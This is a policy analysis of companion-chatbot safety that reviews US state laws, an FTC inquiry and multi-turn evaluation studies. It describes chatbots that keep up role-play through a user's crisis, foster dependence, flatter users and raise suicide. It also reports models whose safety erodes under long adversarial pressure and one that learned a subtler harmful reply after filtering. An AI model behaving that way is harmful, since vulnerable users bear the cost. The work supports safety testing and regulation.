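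The study tested one model, and the number of messages rose with the number of risk factors, so conversation length alone could explain the withdrawal. Either explanation would be a problem for a companion service, because its users have long conversations. In the C2 test, a reply that gives a helpline number and closes the subject should count as a failure. The companion can keep its name and warm tone while it drops the story, because a dependent user in crisis shouldn't also lose the companion.

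After release, reviewers would read a weekly sample of conversations, including long ones that the detector did not flag. If failures exceeded 1%, the company would restore only the earlier version of its crisis handling, because rolling back the whole model could change everyone's companion overnight and cause H-3.

### What companies and governments now require

OpenAI comes closest to testing for H-1. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests for new models, alongside suicide and self-harm. This gives the company a signal before launch that it lacked when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) calls OpenAI's approach world-leading on unhealthy relationships with chatbots but light on accountability and transparency. OpenAI designs and scores the tests itself, and it also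 decides whether a bad result stops a launch.

New York and California have passed laws that restrict C2. New York passed the first state law on companion chatbots in May 2025. According to ETO AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), it requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and notices that the chatbot isn't human, and the attorney general enforces it. California's SB 243 followed in October. The enacted text, LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), bars a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to anyone unless the company has such a protocol, which must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

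From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made. This number could easily mislead the office. If one service recognises all of its 10,000 users in crisis and another recognises only 1,000 of its 10,000, the second will report fewer referrals and look safer.

An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have provided better signals by requiring companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. Garcia alleges that her son's character did raise it. That version also required independent audits, and another California Legislature analysis mentions measures on addictive engagement. None of this became law in 2025. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a review by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science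 (JCOTS), reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after changes the industry had requested.

In the first seven months of 2026, governors in 16 states signed chatbot laws. JCOTS finds that most proposals share the same parts, such as regular notices, crisis protocols, annual reports and extra protection for minors. Two of the laws, Oregon's and Washington's, regulate the chatbot's behaviour in more detail, as the clause-by-clause *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) shows. From January 2027, Oregon bars companion chatbots from responding to a minor's goodbye with simulated loneliness or distress. It also requires "additional intervention" when a user of any age keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, but doesn't define the term. Washington requires companies to prevent eight manipulative techniques with minors, including romantic bonding and encouraging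 isolation from family, which together cover C1.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on minors, AB 1064, because he thought it might effectively ban them from using chatbots, and promised to work on another (his message appears in a California Legislature analysis). In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, the Californian teenager who died in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill.

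Of these laws, *SB 1119* (full text in GovBuddy, 2026) comes closest to requiring a hazard analysis. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must take reasonable steps against the risks it finds. The chatbot may not express romantic interest in a child or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and notifications are off. Only a parent can change these defaults.

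Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text requires less. If the threat is credible and imminent, the company must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. The text also wisely exempts the company from notifying a parent if that would put the child in serious danger.

SB 1119 has two weaknesses in timing. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the break reminder every three hours, and these appear to lapse six months before the new duties begin, because most Californian laws take effect the following January. It also requires independent audits from 2029, but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. The exemption would probably cover services like Replika, whose 250,000 subscribers would have brought in about $17 million a year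 in 2023, and Character.AI, for which the Garcia complaint's figures suggest a similar sum.

New York's second law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), was signed in October 2026. From January 2027, it bars companies from offering minors twelve features, including flattery, emotional appeals and any suggestion of a personal relationship. Companies must check that a user is an adult before offering these features, which addresses R3 as well as C1. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

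One of the twelve features shows how a safety rule can cut off feedback. The clause bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or wellbeing that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. Legislators presumably wanted to stop companions from exploiting confidences, but read literally, the clause would also stop a chatbot from using a plain statement about suicide on Monday to interpret an ambiguous one on Tuesday. OpenAI's safety summaries are designed to provide this kind of context. California's new law exempts information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory. New York's clause has no such exemption, and the attorney general could usefully add one through the rules the law allows.

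The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025. According to JCOTS, it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and the company now called SpaceXAI to explain how they evaluate their companions' safety, limit harm to children and inform parents. Luka is not on the list. The inquiry gives the FTC information but does not restrict what the companies do.

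| Measure | What it adds to the control loop | UCAs it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance | A signal to the company before launch | C1 |
| New York's 2025 law | A restriction: no companion without a suicide protocol | C2 |
| California's SB 243 | The same restriction, and a yearly report to the state | C2 |
| Oregon's and Washington's laws | Restrictions on behaviour towards minors, and public counts of crisis referrals | C1, C2 |
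| California's SB 1119 | Restrictions for minors, a possible signal to parents, and audit summaries for the attorney general | R3, C1, C2, part of C4 |
| New York's 2026 law | Restrictions on twelve features for minors | R3, C1 |
| FTC inquiry | Companies' answers to a regulator | None directly |

### Vague rules and defensive chatbots

In *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, written for a technology trade association, Sepe (2026) called the definitions in New York's bill vague and subjective and predicted a chilling effect on AI that benefits young people. Gluck, who works for a nonprofit rather than the companies, has a similar worry. She told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

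Flattery is hard to identify, because a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old her essay is good may be flattering her or judging the essay accurately. The ban on encouraging secrecy is much easier to apply. For the vaguer terms, the attorney general could publish a few hundred example replies, marked as allowed or prohibited, and developers could test their models against them.

Techdirt objects more broadly that liability itself makes chatbots less helpful. It argues that if a company can't predict which conversation will end in a lawsuit, it will avoid the subject of mental health, and people will take their troubles somewhere worse. The article mentions a study of about 1,000 Replika users in which 30 said the app had helped them avoid suicide. It proposes a liability shield for companies that try to help, like the one American law gives websites for moderating users' posts.

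SB 243 is narrower than this argument suggests. It requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not at every sign of sadness, and people can sue under it only if a violation injured them. But it leaves other law in place, so a company that follows the protocol could still face a negligence claim like Garcia's, and its lawyers may well prefer silence. A legal shield could reduce the fear of such claims if companies had to pass a published test to qualify, such as the one for C2, which limits both missed disclosures and needless interruptions. A shield that required only good intentions would have protected Character.AI even if its characters never stepped out of the story.

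### Withdrawal and training objectives

Apart from the general crisis and disclosure rules, nearly all of these restrictions protect only minors. Travis Butterworth, the 47-year-old who lost his Replika, would get a notice that the chatbot isn't human and a referral if he mentioned suicide. None of the California, New York, Oregon or Washington laws requires a company to warn him before removing or changing his companion, and JCOTS's list of common provisions doesn't include withdrawal either.

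SB 1119 comes close, because removing a major feature might count as a substantial modification and so require a risk assessment. But the law covers harms "caused by the child's use of a companion chatbot", and a company could argue that grief after a removal comes from no longer using the chatbot. The law may also produce its own version of R1. On 1 July 2027, a 16-year-old who spends five hours a day with a character will be limited to two unless a parent intervenes. Companies could lower the limit in steps during the spring, but they are not required to.

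A withdrawal rule could require companies to meet the R1 terms for adults and to file a closure plan when they launch, as Knox and colleagues recommend. A company that runs out of money may be unable to build an export tool in its last month, so there is good reason to require one at launch. Regulators also need a rule, which could require them to ask what will happen to the adults who depend on a service before blocking it.

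No law specifies what companies may train a chatbot to maximise. Oregon's law bars variable rewards that "maximize engagement" among minors, and New York's bars outputs that optimise engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails. Both regulate what the chatbot does with a user, so a company may still train it to maximise the chance that a user will write again, provided its behaviour stays within the rules. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, filtering out one kind of harmful reply sometimes led the model to learn a subtler one. SB 1119 limits the use of children's personal information to purposes such as providing the product and protecting safety. This might stop a company from training for engagement on their chats, though the company could argue that training is part of maintaining the product.

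Lawmakers have reason to be wary of choosing training objectives themselves, because methods change quickly and a banned signal may have harmless uses. A lighter rule would require companies to record what their reward predicts, give that record to the auditor, and show that a version with higher engagement has not made users more dependent. Meta and Chai could add questions about dependence to the trials they already run.

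Fraser and colleagues think that lists of prohibited behaviour, however long, miss the main problem. A company that provides someone's closest relationship has power over that person, and it can abuse that power without its chatbot saying anything prohibited. They propose an open-ended duty of care that would require companies to respond to harms nobody had listed. Replika's feature removal supports their argument, because it was a business decision that no filter on the chatbot's words would have caught.

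A developer can't test for compliance with a general duty before launch, and may learn what the duty meant only from a judge several years later. For C2, a specific threshold is clearly better. For R1, the duty would add something that the traceability table can't, because the ways to hurt an attached user are hard to list. The duty and the table can coexist, and a court could treat a company's neglect of its own table as evidence that it had not taken care.

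### Tests for harm that builds up slowly

A test for H-1 has to follow whole conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SIM-VAIL. It combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or becoming dependent on the chatbot, to create 30 simulated users. A language model played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

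Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for overall concerning behaviour, at 1.02, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Because Anthropic's models also played the users and did the scoring, the researchers repeated the audit of Claude with an OpenAI model in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.

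Risk grew as conversations went on, earlier and more sharply when the user sought dependence or glorified their condition. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that supportive replies were most dangerous when they reinforced the user's particular problem. Constant reassurance, for example, can strengthen a fear of abandonment. They also replaced the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more with a calmer one. The chatbot's later replies were then less concerning for at least five turns, so a filter that corrects the first bad reply may also improve the ones that follow.

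The scores are less precise than they look. When 27 clinicians rated a sample of replies, their ratings correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49, and with each other's at only 0.41. The simulated users also tried to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often real users encounter them. The main limitation for a companion service is that the researchers tested the underlying models without character descriptions or long-term memory. A developer could use the same method for C1 by adding both, along with simulated teenagers and far more than ten turns.

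More turns might change the result a great deal. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models with a simulated user who kept pressing for harmful information. Depending on the model and topic, 85–100% of answers were safe at the first reply, but only 15–44% were safe after about fifty replies. Safety kept falling even in stretches where the user's messages became milder, which suggests that a model's earlier concessions make later ones more likely. The study covered medical advice and weapons, not attachment, and used a single automated classifier to judge the answers. Still, the result is a good reason to test C2 after 400 messages as well as after one.

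Simulations can show that a chatbot encourages dependence, but they can't show whether people become dependent on it. A full set of tests would therefore run on three timescales.

| Timescale | Test | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One evening | Simulated users chat for up to 400 messages | Role-play that continues through a crisis; clingy goodbyes |
| Two months | The same simulated user returns for 60 sessions, with memory switched on | A character that gradually becomes more possessive |
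| One year | The company randomly assigns real adults to different training targets and surveys them | Growing dependence; less satisfying friendships |

The year-long test needs many people, because the harm may be small on average or confined to a few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in severe dependence from 2% to 3% of users, a company would need about 3,800 survey answers in each group. If a third of users answered, it would need to survey about 11,500 people per group, little more than the 10,000 that Chai used to measure retention. The people worst affected may be the least likely to answer, so the company should also follow up a random sample of those who don't respond.

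A company that updates its model every month would replace it twelve times during a year-long study, so the groups should differ in their models' training target, which can stay the same from one version to the next.
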